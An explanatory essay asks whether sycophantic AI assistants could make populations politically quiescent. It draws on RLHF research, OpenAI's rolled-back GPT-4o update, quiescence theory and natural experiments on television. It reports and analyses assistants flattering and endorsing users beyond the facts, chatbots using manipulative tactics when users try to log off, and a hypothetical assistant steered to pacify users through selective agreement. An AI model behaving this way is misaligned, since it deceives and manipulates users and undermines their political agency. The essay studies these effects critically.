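# Could Agreeable AI Assistants Make a Population Politically Passive?

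## What is a sycophantic assistant, and what is political quiescence?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People use the assistants for office work, programming and advice about their own lives. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using it each week in the spring of 2025. Researchers often find that such assistants show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user beyond what the facts or a fair judgement warrant.

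The political worry is that a person with a complaint against the authorities will take it to an assistant, feel heard, and do nothing further. If enough people did this, political participation (lawful attempts to influence government, such as voting, petitioning, contacting officials, organising and protesting) and dissent (open disagreement with those in power, lawful or not) could decline across a country while the causes of complaint remained. The opposite is also possible, since a person who keeps hearing that they are right may become more willing to act.

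### How training on ratings rewards agreement

A newly trained language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so companies train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company first shows the model examples of ideal replies. It then has the model write its own replies to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. To produce the scores, developers usually have people compare pairs of replies, then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

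If the people who compare replies tend to prefer agreement, the reward model learns that preference and training can amplify it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate by how much. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model is equally likely to agree or to correct it. If the agreeing reply scores one point higher, its probability rises from 50% to about 73% when β is 1, and to 88% when β is 2. A model that starts out 99% likely to correct the user changes much less, with agreement rising from 1% to just under 3% when β is 1. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency to agree, mainly where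 the model was already close to evenly split.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's hint at a wrong answer to factual questions, then produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On the rest, the correcting replies scored higher, and choosing the top-scoring reply made the model less sycophantic. Across all the prompts, though, a model sided with mistaken users more often after RLHF than before. These questions all had known answers. Raters would seem to have less reason to prefer a correction on the many political questions that have none, but the experiment did not test that.

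People seem to like being agreed with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated its replies about 9% higher in quality than those who got a more critical one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people try unlabeled agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the agreeing one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

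The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. By the night of April 27, the company was trying to make the model less sycophantic by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model before the user types anything. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. One of those changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

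OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, but a few expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users approved of it, and later called this the wrong decision. That approval had also helped cause the sycophancy.

### Validation, endorsement of a belief, endorsement of an action

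An assistant can be "agreeable" in three separate ways. Emotional validation tells a person that their feelings are understandable, while endorsement tells them either that their belief is true or that their action is right. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. An assistant that answers "no, you did what was right for you" endorses the user's action while contradicting their belief.

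Suppose a tenant tells an assistant that her flat has had mould for a year and her son coughs all night. She says the city council stopped inspecting rented homes because landlords pay for the councillors' campaigns, and that she is going to organise a rent strike. The assistant could reply that a year of this would make anyone angry. It could say that it doesn't know why the inspections stopped, but that she could check the minutes of the vote and the councillors' lists of donors. It could also say that whether to strike is up to her and her neighbours, that a strike puts tenants at risk of eviction in many places, and that a tenants' union could explain the local rules. This reply validates her anger and helps her check her account of the council and weigh her plan, without endorsing or rejecting either.

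There is good evidence that soothing and endorsing are separate behaviours in practice as well as in principle. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 9,000 replies by the model GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. Two other AI models scored each reply for comfort, for offering another way to see the situation, and for agreeing with the poster's explanation or moral verdict. Comfort and agreement were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. GPT-5.6 gave more comfort than usual when told to answer as either a close friend or a therapist, but it agreed more as a friend and less as a therapist.

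Ordinary raters had trouble seeing the difference. By majority vote, they caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters agreed on, and they found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful. The trained raters themselves agreed only moderately about endorsement, so the category may be part of the problem. Even so, the result suggests that enjoyment may not be the only reason users reward flattery. They may sometimes reward a warm reply without noticing that it also contains endorsement. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, describes how models learn to confuse empathic support with endorsement when ratings reward affirmation.

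*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) treats validation as a matter of degree and objects only to excess. Endorsement is not always sycophantic either. Chi and colleagues point out that moral agreement may be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly. If the donor lists and the minutes support the tenant's claim, an assistant that has seen them and still declines to say so also fails her, though not through sycophancy.

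### Quiescence and the conditions that resemble it

Political quiescence is a lack of political action among people who have a grievance and could act on it. The term draws heavily on the work of John Gaventa, who studied a poor mining valley in Appalachia. *Beyond the Prepositions* (Gaventa, 2020) restates his original question of why people stay quiet amid glaring inequality, when one would expect upheaval. Pacification means deliberately making people quiescent without removing the grievance.

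Quiescence looks the same from outside as several other conditions. If no tenant in the building ever contacts the council, the reason could be any of the following.

| Condition | What lies behind the inaction | What an observer would have to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contentment | The grievance has gone | The flats are dry, and tenants who used to complain report no problem |
| Apathy | There never was a grievance | Tenants know about the issue and, even when they answer anonymously, do not care about it |
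| Fear | A threat keeps people silent | Tenants complain in private but not in public, and speak up once the threat lifts |
| Free choice | People have thought about acting and decided against it | Tenants know how they could act, give a reason for not doing so, and keep to it when they learn more |
| Quiescence | The grievance remains and people could act | The mould is still there, neither threat nor considered choice explains the silence, and similar tenants elsewhere do act |

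We cannot sort people into these rows by counting votes or protests. Political scientists ran into this problem when they used county figures from Mississippi to test whether apathy or fear better explained how many black citizens voted in the years after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Kernell objected in *Comment* that the two explanations mostly predict the same thing, and that researchers could hardly distinguish them using county totals. It helps to measure interest separately from action. Amnå and Ekman (2013) did this in *Standby citizens* and found different kinds of passive citizen, including people who follow politics and stand ready to act, people who are simply unengaged, and people who are disillusioned with politics.

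Discussions of passivity usually give too little weight to people's free choice to stay out of politics. MacKenzie and Moore (2020), in *Democratic Non-Participation*, note that everyone turns down most of their chances to take part, because time is limited. Some people stay out for democratic reasons, for instance to leave a decision to those whom it affects more. In these cases, the person recognises a real opportunity to take part and reflects on it. They also concede that where a hidden structure of power constrains people, nobody can know whether those people truly prefer to stay out.

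That concession matters because an assistant that soothed people thoroughly would also change what they told a pollster. The tenant might come to say that the mould no longer bothers her, and a survey would count her as content. The sociologist Steven Lukes addressed the same problem in *Power: A Radical View*, first published in 1974. He argues that anyone who attributes people's silence to power must show that they would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and how they were prevented from doing so. His main example is Matthew Crenson's research on two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted against the pollution in 1949, while Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, waited until 1962. The comparison gives a reason to think that Gary's people would have acted sooner under other conditions. Lukes also recommends watching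 what people do when control relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they gain a new way to escape their situation. For assistants, the nearest equivalent would be to compare users with similar non-users who have the same grievance.

Critics have long complained that this method lets an outside observer pick any event that didn't happen and blame power for it. Clean air is an easy case because almost nobody wants to breathe poison, but few political grievances are as clear. The safest approach is to start with complaints people have expressed and see what happens to them. Observers can also miss action that does take place. When Gaventa returned to the valley he had studied, he found dozens of examples of organising and resistance, some new and some that his first study had overlooked.

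### Why pacification needs selective agreement

An assistant that agrees with everyone also agrees with dissidents. If a user says that the council is corrupt and that they plan to fill the square with tenants, a thoroughly sycophantic assistant will call them brave and help with the placards. The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe favours whatever position the user signals, so it can favour both sides of the same dispute. The GPT-4o update fits this picture. OpenAI reported that, as well as flattering people, it had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which are unlikely to keep the public calm.

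To pacify someone, then, an assistant has to agree selectively. It comforts the person but leaves out the political claim or turns it into something else. It would tell the tenant that she has been wonderfully patient, that no parent should have to live like this, and that a dehumidifier and a regular bedtime may help her son. Everything in the reply could be kind and true, but it would not mention the council.

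The selection can also happen later, between the belief and the action. One campaigner in Gary recalled that US Steel's executives would "agree that air pollution was terrible, and pat you on the head", and then do nothing either way. He said something might have come of it if there had been a fight. The executives fully agreed with the complaint, but they never made a commitment or gave people an opposition to organise against. A chatbot could do the same by agreeing that the council is corrupt and adding that councils always are.

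Selective agreement is hard to guard against because it resembles a sensible cure for sycophancy. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, therapist-style replies contained more comfort, more alternative interpretations and less agreement with the user's view of events. That is probably an improvement for someone brooding over a friend's careless remark, but it could lead someone with an accurate complaint about the council to treat a public problem as a private one. The parallel with politics is an inference, because Chi and colleagues studied posts about personal distress and looked only at the first reply. If it holds, a developer could reduce sycophancy and increase quiescence with the same change.

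An assistant generally has to agree selectively to quiet people, but there is one important exception. An assistant that agrees with everyone reinforces the attitudes users already have, and many people are already resigned about politics. A sycophantic assistant will agree with someone who writes that voting is pointless. If the resigned outnumber the rebellious, an assistant with no political slant could still lower overall participation.

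### Unwanted, tolerated and deliberate

The same soothing reply can contribute to political quiescence whether or not anyone intends it. A company may train its assistant to satisfy users, and some of them may lose interest in politics as a side effect that nobody wants. Someone may also know about the side effect and tolerate it, perhaps because the product sells well or because a quiet public is convenient. Or a company or government may design the assistant to have this effect. Only deliberate design is pacification as defined above, though all three can leave a population equally passive.

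The GPT-4o episode shows how an unintended side effect can become a tolerated one. OpenAI did not intend to make the model flatter users, and it withdrew the update within days of seeing its effects. If it had kept the update because users liked it, the flattery would have become a tolerated side effect even though the model had not changed. Lukes offers a way to judge the cases in between. In his view, a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers and is responsible for the harm even if its scientists did not know of the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette makers did not exercise that kind of power, he argues, before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, once an assistant's political side effects can be measured, its provider cannot plead ignorance of them for long.

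Transcripts alone will rarely show how an assistant came to reply as it does. Evidence that a company tolerated an effect would have to come from its internal tests and how its staff interpreted them. Evidence that the effect was designed would be in the training data, the system prompt, or the orders and laws the company operates under.

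## Why would anyone expect agreeable AI to keep people quiet?

The idea that comfort can keep people obedient is far older than chatbots. The main thinkers who developed it disagreed about how comfort does this, and most present-day warnings about AI are based on one of their explanations.

### Comfort as a means of rule

The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville toured the United States in the 1830s and came home worried about a mild form of despotism. In *Democracy in America*, he imagines citizens who live apart from one another, busy with small pleasures, under a government that meets their needs and keeps them "in perpetual childhood". As the government manages more of daily life, people have fewer occasions to decide things for themselves and slowly lose the ability. They might still vote, but Tocqueville expected them to leave their dependence only long enough to choose a master,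 so high election turnout would not rule out this kind of passivity.

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, citizens take a harmless pill called soma whenever they feel low. *Brave New World Revisited* (1958) called the daily ration an insurance against "social unrest and the spread of subversive ideas", because the drug removes the distress that might otherwise lead to trouble. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton had suspected the mass media of a similar effect a decade earlier. Huxley thought a ruler would only need to make the pills available, not force anyone to take them, and pointed out that American doctors were already writing 48 million prescriptions for tranquillisers a year. He also expected a dictator to vary the dose, with pharmacists pushing stimulants during a national crisis and tranquillisers between crises. The provider of an AI assistant could do this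 more easily, since it can change the assistant's manner for every user by rewriting the system prompt.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) argues that a rich industrial society can produce the same result without a dictator, by creating needs in people and then satisfying them. A worker who watches the same television programmes as the boss and visits the same resorts sees little reason to oppose the system that supplies both, and anyone who refuses to go along looks neurotic. Marcuse called these needs "false" because they serve the interests that hold people down, and he called the happiness of satisfying them "euphoria in unhappiness". He also argued that such a society rejects ideas that go beyond the existing order or restates them in its own terms. An assistant does something similar when it recommends a dehumidifier to the tenant, because it turns her complaint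 about the council into a question of what to buy.

Murray Edelman, an American political scientist, made a narrower claim that is easier to check. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, Edelman (1960) asked why the people a business regulation is meant to protect so often stay quiet about its results. He distinguished an interest in resources, such as lower prices, from an interest in symbols which suggest that someone has dealt with a threat. A new law and a new agency can supply the symbol even when, as earlier studies of regulation had found, the law fails to deliver what it promised, so the group goes quiet without having gained much. (Edelman used "quiescence" more broadly than it is used here, to include people who never cared.) In *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance*, Edelman (1975) argued that describing poor people's dealings with officials as joint participation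 rather than conflict itself encourages quiescence. An assistant could do this by telling the tenant that she and the council are partners in getting her flat repaired, and directing her to the council's feedback form.

Gaventa looked for such processes in the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, for the 1980 book *Power and Powerlessness*. The study built on Lukes, who had argued that power works in three ways. The powerful can win open disputes, keep an issue from coming up at all, or shape what people want so that no dispute arises. Looking back on the study in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) writes that corporations controlled the valley's land and minerals, and that over time this let some issues and voices into politics and shut out others. At the extreme, people came to accept an unjust order and even to defend it.

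The valley is the best real case in this literature, but it gives only limited support to the worry about soothing machines, because the companies there had power over people's livelihoods as well as their opinions. Silence can also have much harsher causes than soothing. Discard Studies' *New Article Alert! Power, Quiescence, and Pollution* (2014) summarises research by Thomas Shriver, Alison Adams and Chris Messer on local industrial pollution, which found that elites who failed to head off a challenge could turn to vilifying and isolating activists, economic retribution, threats and violence. Comfort may keep people quiet only when it is backed by economic power or force, and neither Gaventa's study nor this one could separate their effects.

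### Who now says this about AI

Henning Meyer, editor-in-chief of the online magazine Social Europe, makes the most purely commercial version of the argument in the magazine's *From Surveillance To Sedation* (2025). Meyer argues that technology companies used to profit from collecting people's data and now profit from keeping them in pleasant illusions, including virtual worlds, AI-generated video and companion chatbots, which are built more for lasting emotional conversation than for tasks. Meyer calls the product "digital sedation" and thinks it feeds on itself, because lonely people turn to artificial companions, their real relationships weaken, and the companions become even more attractive. In Meyer's view, political passivity is a by-product, because users come to treat the world as something to escape from and stop trying to change it. Meyer also took the rush into companionship as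 a sign that language models had hit serious barriers. The models have improved a great deal since, but companies can profit from lonely customers whether or not the models improve.

Jacobin's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys*, published in April 2026 and reposted by ZNetwork, makes a socialist version of the argument. It starts from Karl Marx's account of alienation, in which workers feel a gap between the history and expectations they bring to a job and what the job makes of them. Movements for change grow out of that discontent. A chatbot has no life of its own that could give rise to discontent. It produces its answers from records of the past, so they tend to reproduce the existing order. It also tells users that they are right, which spares them the friction of dealing with other people. The essay suggests that if people hand over their reflection to chatbots,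 and even the wording of their complaints, they may lose the ability to sense that something is wrong.

The last step of this argument is the weakest. Someone who takes a grievance to a chatbot has usually felt it already, as a tenant does who can see the mould. The argument is more convincing for grievances that people recognise only by talking to each other. A tenant who pays an unlawful fee may not question it until a neighbour mentions paying it too.

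Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* predicts that AI will weaken the independent associations on which democracy depends. The essay contrasts Egypt, where the old regime had repressed or co-opted such groups, with Tunisia, where an autonomous trade union pressed the new government to become democratic after the Arab Spring. Companion chatbots could weaken such groups by getting people used to flattery and instant replies, while AI-generated entertainment keeps them distracted. But soothing conversation is a small part of the essay's case. It also expects AI to spread hatred and encourage political violence, which is the opposite of passivity, and it expects much of the suppression to come from surveillance and armed robots.

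The fullest academic statement of this argument is *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges* (2026), by the Harvard law professor Martha Minow. Minow compares autocratic government with generative AI and argues that both produce deference, passivity and "pacification", a word she uses for effects that nobody need have intended. Chatbots answer quickly and confidently, flatter their users, and often use manipulative tactics when someone tries to log off. People defer to them, hand over more of their thinking and get out of practice, much as Tocqueville feared they would under an attentive government. Minow blames companies' business strategies and says the technology itself doesn't require these effects. She cites a supporting study of about a thousand high school students, in which those whose AI tutor made them do the thinking retained more.

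The essays and the lecture give reasons to suspect an effect on political participation, but they offer little direct evidence of one and do not measure it. Minow and the *Jacobin* essay both cite an experiment on writing essays with AI help. Over four months, participants who used a language model did worse than those who worked unaided, both on measures of brain activity and on the essays themselves. This is weak evidence about political action such as a rent strike. A person who puts less effort into an essay may simply find essays dull, and could spend the saved hour at a tenants' meeting.

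### The argument in six premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument in order. Put together, their claims come to something like this:

1. Many people bring grievances with a political side to AI assistants.
2. The assistants usually respond agreeably, with comfort, praise or endorsement.
3. This lowers the person's anger, redirects the grievance from a public cause to a private one, or replaces conversations with other people.
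4. A person who is less angry, who no longer sees a public cause, or who has fewer such conversations is less likely to take political action.
5. These losses add up across the population, and gains among people whom assistants mobilise do not cancel them out.
6. Someone can steer how the assistants respond, and does so in order to keep people quiet.

The accidental version needs the first five premises, and the deliberate version also needs the sixth. If a company or government merely tolerates the effect, the first five must hold, and someone must know about the effect and let it continue.

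Premise 3 offers three routes, and the argument needs only one of them. Lower anger is Huxley's route, redirection is closer to Edelman and Marcuse, and the loss of human contact is closer to Tocqueville. An experiment showing that chatbots leave people as angry as before would therefore weaken only the first route. An assistant has to be soothing to lower anger, but it could replace a neighbour merely by answering more quickly, without flattery and even while keeping someone furious. A man who spends every evening hearing from a chatbot that the council is corrupt may be angrier than anyone on his street and still never meet the people he would need for a protest.

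Adding the sixth premise also makes some of the others easier to satisfy. Whoever steers the assistants can order the selective agreement that pacification requires instead of relying on ordinary sycophancy. The effect also doesn't have to reach most of the population. If the ten tenants who would have knocked on doors stay at home, nobody invites the other ninety to join, whatever their own assistants told them. But a steered assistant has to keep its users, and people who notice that it avoids certain subjects may switch to another, if the law and the market leave them one. An unsteered assistant doesn't have this problem, but it agrees with rebels too, which makes premise 5 much harder to satisfy.

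### Hidden resistance

The political scientist James Scott doubted that people at the bottom of a hierarchy are as quiet as they seem. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott argued that Gaventa had asked the wrong question. These people often act as if they had more power than they do, and Scott thought this persistent defiance was what needed explaining. In his view, no system of power has ever secured complete consent, and much resistance stays hidden from elites and visiting researchers.

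Gaventa accepts much of this and counts it among the most useful criticisms the book received. Local people had helped build two organising groups that fought destructive mining and unequal taxes and later spread across Tennessee and Kentucky. Others set up community land trusts, or borrowed the tactics of the civil rights sit-ins to oppose blasting away mountaintops for coal. An observer who looked only at presidential elections would have missed this and seen a poor community backing conservative politics, since about 80% of voters in the valley's four counties chose Donald Trump in 2016. Gaventa (2019), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, criticises commentators on rural Trump voters for overlooking such resistance. Gaventa and Schwartzman, in *Power and Just Transitions*, follow the same struggle through the decline of coal, as new forms of power appeared beside the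 old ones.

Scott's objection is strongest against the most extreme version of the thesis, in which assistants persuade a whole population that all is well. It is weaker against the claim that somewhat fewer people would act. Gaventa also warns that Scott's approach may lead researchers to celebrate small acts of defiance without asking whether they change anything larger. Grumbling privately to a chatbot is a good example of such an act. Scott's hidden dissent happens among people who share a position and talk where the powerful cannot hear them. A conversation with a commercial assistant has neither feature, since it involves no one else in the user's position and passes through a company's computers.

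### Passive audiences and a theory that is hard to refute

Critics also complain that theories of this kind treat people as empty vessels. Marcuse invites this criticism by describing media audiences as "preconditioned receptacles". He answered the objection that he overrated the power of the media by saying that the conditioning starts long before anyone turns on a radio or television. That may save the general theory, but it does little to support a worry about chatbots in particular, because an assistant would have less effect on people who were already resigned.

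Users of an assistant are also more active than a television audience. They choose the subject, can argue back, and can ask for a letter of complaint instead of sympathy. But an active user may be looking for comfort, and an assistant, unlike a television programme, can change its approach from one message to the next if the user is doubtful. Users seem to have more control than the older theories assumed, but that control may not always lead them towards politics.

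It is harder to say what evidence would count against the theory. Marcuse held that individuals must ultimately judge for themselves which of their needs are real, but that their answers don't count while others manipulate them. He also denied that any tribunal had the right to answer for them, so nobody's testimony could refute him. Events might have refuted him, since the United States went through mass protests over civil rights and the Vietnam War in the decade after Huxley's 48 million prescriptions. A defender could say that the people on tranquillisers stayed at home, or that the protests left the system intact. Either reply may be true, but a theory that can explain both a quiet country and mass protest predicts neither. Minow also acknowledges that people have warned that bicycles and telephones would make humans lose abilities, and that Socrates warned the same about writing.

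The argument depends on several premises, and each could be false on its own. For example, agreeable AI might soothe users who have a housing complaint. If those users still contacted the council as often as similar non-users, the thesis would be wrong about that kind of action.

### AI as a political voice

The opposite view is that assistants help people take part in politics. Tocqueville thought that citizens of a democracy were weak because they stood alone, and that the remedies were associations, independent courts and, above all, a free press. He wrote that printing put "a powerful weapon within every man's reach", even for the loneliest. An assistant that can write a clear letter, explain a planning law or translate a petition seems to be a similar weapon.

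*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) sets out this case in detail while examining a more troubling use of AI, in campaign apps that send out a central instruction, have AI rewrite it in each supporter's style, and leave real people to post the results under their own names. A defender could compare this to a trade union, because citizens who go unheard individually beside advertisers and influencers pool their influence. People who hold an opinion but cannot argue for it get persuasive prose, which they can edit before posting. In a censored country, an AI model trained on the censors' rules could help dissidents word their opposition so that it gets through. The app could also publish thousands of messages at once, so that nobody has to risk going first.

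Kunst and colleagues accept that such a tool is possible but conclude that the commercial apps fail all four of their conditions for one. Poor groups must be able to use the system on much the same terms as rich ones, participants must be able to see who is behind an instruction, they must be able to change the text substantially, and the operator must be identifiable and subject to the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. States can also use similar technology against dissent. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that profiles political targets and generates propaganda, with campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election.

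A tenant who asks an ordinary assistant for help with a letter is in a better position than a user of these apps. She starts from her own complaint, she can rewrite every line, and the help costs her little or nothing. No campaign has told her what to say, though hidden instructions remain a danger because she cannot normally see the system prompt. For this everyday use, the case that AI gives people a political voice seems fairly strong.

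The worry about passivity remains, though, because one assistant can give voice to some users and quiet others. Unlike a newspaper, a conversation with an assistant reaches nobody else until the user does something with it. If assistants do get more people to speak up, that could cause other problems. Kunst and colleagues warn that people who learn that software scripted their neighbours' appeals may stop trusting any appeal and withdraw from civic life. Officials may also find it harder to tell what the public wants. A council that receives five hundred fluent letters about mould, and suspects that a machine wrote most of them, may give each one less weight than it once gave a single handwritten letter.

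## Did earlier media make people less politically active?

In 1948 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton suggested that newspapers and radio could make people politically passive by keeping them well informed. Their essay, *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action*, describes a citizen who follows the news, forms opinions about it and discusses what ought to happen. This takes up the evening and feels like taking part in politics, so the citizen comes to "mistake knowing about problems of the day for doing something about them". Lazarsfeld and Merton called this effect the narcotizing dysfunction. They had little doubt that it existed but admitted nobody knew how large it was.

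The effect of media on political activity is hard to measure because people choose what they watch and read. If heavy television viewers vote less, television may have put them off voting, or people with no interest in politics may watch more television. The best studies avoid this problem by using natural experiments, in which something unrelated to politics, such as a mountain or a delay in issuing licences, decided which places got a new medium. These studies suggest that some media did make people a little less politically active, though seldom in the way that Lazarsfeld and Merton described.

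### Entertainment that displaced the news

Television reached some American cities more than ten years before others. Part of the gap was accidental, because the government banned new stations during the Second World War, and regulators stopped issuing licences from 1948 to 1952 while they dealt with interference between stations. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) used these delays to compare turnout in 3,081 counties. Each year of television lowered congressional turnout by about 0.14 percentage points. The effect was about 0.2 points a year in midterm elections and too small to distinguish from zero in presidential years. Gentzkow's preferred estimate is that television had lowered midterm turnout by 5.6 points by 1970, about half of the decline since the 1950s. Other reasonable models gave estimates between 4.1 and 9.5 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain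 than its size.

The likely reason is that television replaced better sources of political news. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes, and a newscast's text would have filled about three columns of a newspaper's front page. In a 1952 national survey, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have followed it on the radio. They were also much less likely to be able to name a House candidate. A station whose signal covered many congressional districts could give little time to any one race. Gentzkow found that the midterm effect was largest in those areas, but that the number of districts made no difference in presidential years. That pattern would be odd if television had simply made people lazy or content.

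Lazarsfeld and Merton feared that people would know more and do less, but these findings show that Americans with television knew less about their local races and were less likely to vote in them. Entertainment alone doesn't seem to explain this. Radio also offered plenty of it, but Gentzkow cites research showing that radio raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s, perhaps because people could listen and read a newspaper at the same time.

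By 1960, 87% of American households had a television, and those households watched for an average of five and a half hours a day. If a medium people watched that much lowered turnout by only a fraction of a percentage point each year, the claim that AI assistants will make a population politically passive needs strong evidence. But voting is only one kind of political action, and Gentzkow's data cannot show whether television kept people away from meetings or marches.

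Italian commercial television offers a purer test of the effect of entertainment. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's network, Mediaset, filled its schedule with soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows, and it had no news programmes until 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compared similar towns that had better or worse reception in 1985 because of hills. Mediaset had inherited most of its transmitters from small local stations long before Berlusconi thought of entering politics, so their locations were unlikely to have been chosen for political reasons. Almost everyone could watch by 1990, so the comparison is between towns that had Mediaset for about seven years and towns that had it for about four.

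When Berlusconi first stood for election in 1994, his party's vote share was about 0.85 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of extra signal strength (a typical difference between towns). The advantage lasted for five elections. Turnout was no lower where the signal was stronger in any of the six elections from 1994 to 2013, and in the last it was half a point higher. But the same difference in signal made people who had been under ten in 1985 about 13 points less likely to say they were interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. They also scored worse on tests of reading and arithmetic. People who were already adults in 1985 showed no loss of interest in politics.

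Turnout figures alone would not have revealed this change. It resembles Tocqueville's picture of citizens who still vote but do little else, although the affected group was so small that a slight fall in its turnout might not show in the figures for whole towns. People did not become more obedient, however, and those who take less interest in politics may still be willing to vote against the people in charge. By 2013 Berlusconi's advantage had vanished, and the towns with early access to Mediaset gave extra votes to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. Durante suggests in the American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019) that television had accustomed people to simple language, which both parties used.

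### Contentment in East Germany

Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that West German television made young East Germans more supportive of their government during the Cold War. Western governments had expected their broadcasts to weaken communist rule, since East Germans, for example, could compare West German news with their own government's propaganda and see how much better people lived across the border.

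Kern and Hainmueller's natural experiment relied on the district of Dresden, where most people could not receive West German television because the transmitters were too far away and high ground blocked the signal. About 64% of young people surveyed in the district never watched it, compared with 2% elsewhere. East Germany's own youth research institute surveyed 3,564 people, mostly in their teens and twenties, in the winter of 1988–89 and kept the results secret. The institute asked whether they believed in Marxism-Leninism, felt attached to East Germany and thought that the state used its power in line with their views. Watching West German television raised agreement by about 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, which Kern and Hainmueller express as an increase of 11–15%.

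A comparison of viewers with non-viewers showed almost no difference, probably because people who disliked the government were keener to watch. Comparisons of AI assistant users with non-users could be biased in the same way, in either direction. Dresden might also have differed from the rest of the country in some other way, so Kern and Hainmueller compared its consumer spending, housing and pollution with those of other districts. They also compared votes in the 1946 state elections, which were held under Soviet occupation but before West German television existed. They found nothing unusual enough to explain the result. A small sample from Greifswald, in another area with poor reception, showed a similar pattern.

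Viewers were not much more afraid of capitalism. Their attachment to West Germany fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. Their satisfaction with their options for free time rose by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. In a country with few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, Western entertainment seems to have made life more bearable and the government easier to tolerate.

There is some evidence that West German television made East Germans less likely to apply to emigrate. Applicants risked losing their jobs, so applying was an act of defiance as well as an attempt to leave. In the parts of the Dresden district without West German television, people filed about 6 applications per 1,000 residents a year, compared with fewer than 3 in the parts with at least some reception. These figures cover only sixteen counties, but officials in the town of Weissenberg reported a similar effect.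 After residents illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials said people were "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials were asking permission to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. In August 1988 the national leadership lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes. It had not designed West German television to calm its citizens, and had tried for years to stop them watching it, but by then it had learned to tolerate the effect.

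Fifteen months later the Berlin Wall fell. If West German television had made people less willing to protest, areas without it should have had the most protests. Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern, a co-author of *Opium for the Masses*, looked for this pattern in police and secret police records of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. They report in *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (Good Authority, 2015) that access to West German television made no measurable difference to where protests happened, after allowing for more than twenty other differences between counties. They were mainly testing whether foreign television had helped people organise, and found no support for that either.

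Contentment reported in a survey may matter little once the neighbours are marching, or two effects may have cancelled out. West German television offered an escape through entertainment, but it also carried serious news, which became more important in 1989. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019) examines East German state television's reporting that year, when the state was trying to hide how many people were fleeing the country. Viewers who could check its reports against Western television saw that the government was lying and turned against the censored programmes.

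Removing a source of comfort can also provoke the unrest it was preventing. When the authorities ordered the removal of a satellite dish that served 4,000 households in Marienberg, mass protests followed, and even local party officials asked to keep it.

### Distraction and lack of curiosity

The East German government discovered the political uses of entertainment by accident, but China's government distracts people on purpose. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) used leaked emails from a local propaganda office to identify government posts and the people who wrote them. They estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year that appear to come from ordinary people. Most praise the country, its history or its achievements, and they tend to appear in bursts. They rarely argue with critics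 or even mention the subject in dispute, although many people had believed that the government paid commenters to defend its policies in online arguments. King told the Harvard Gazette in *Behind China's viral curtain* that the aim was to draw attention away from actual or possible collective action.

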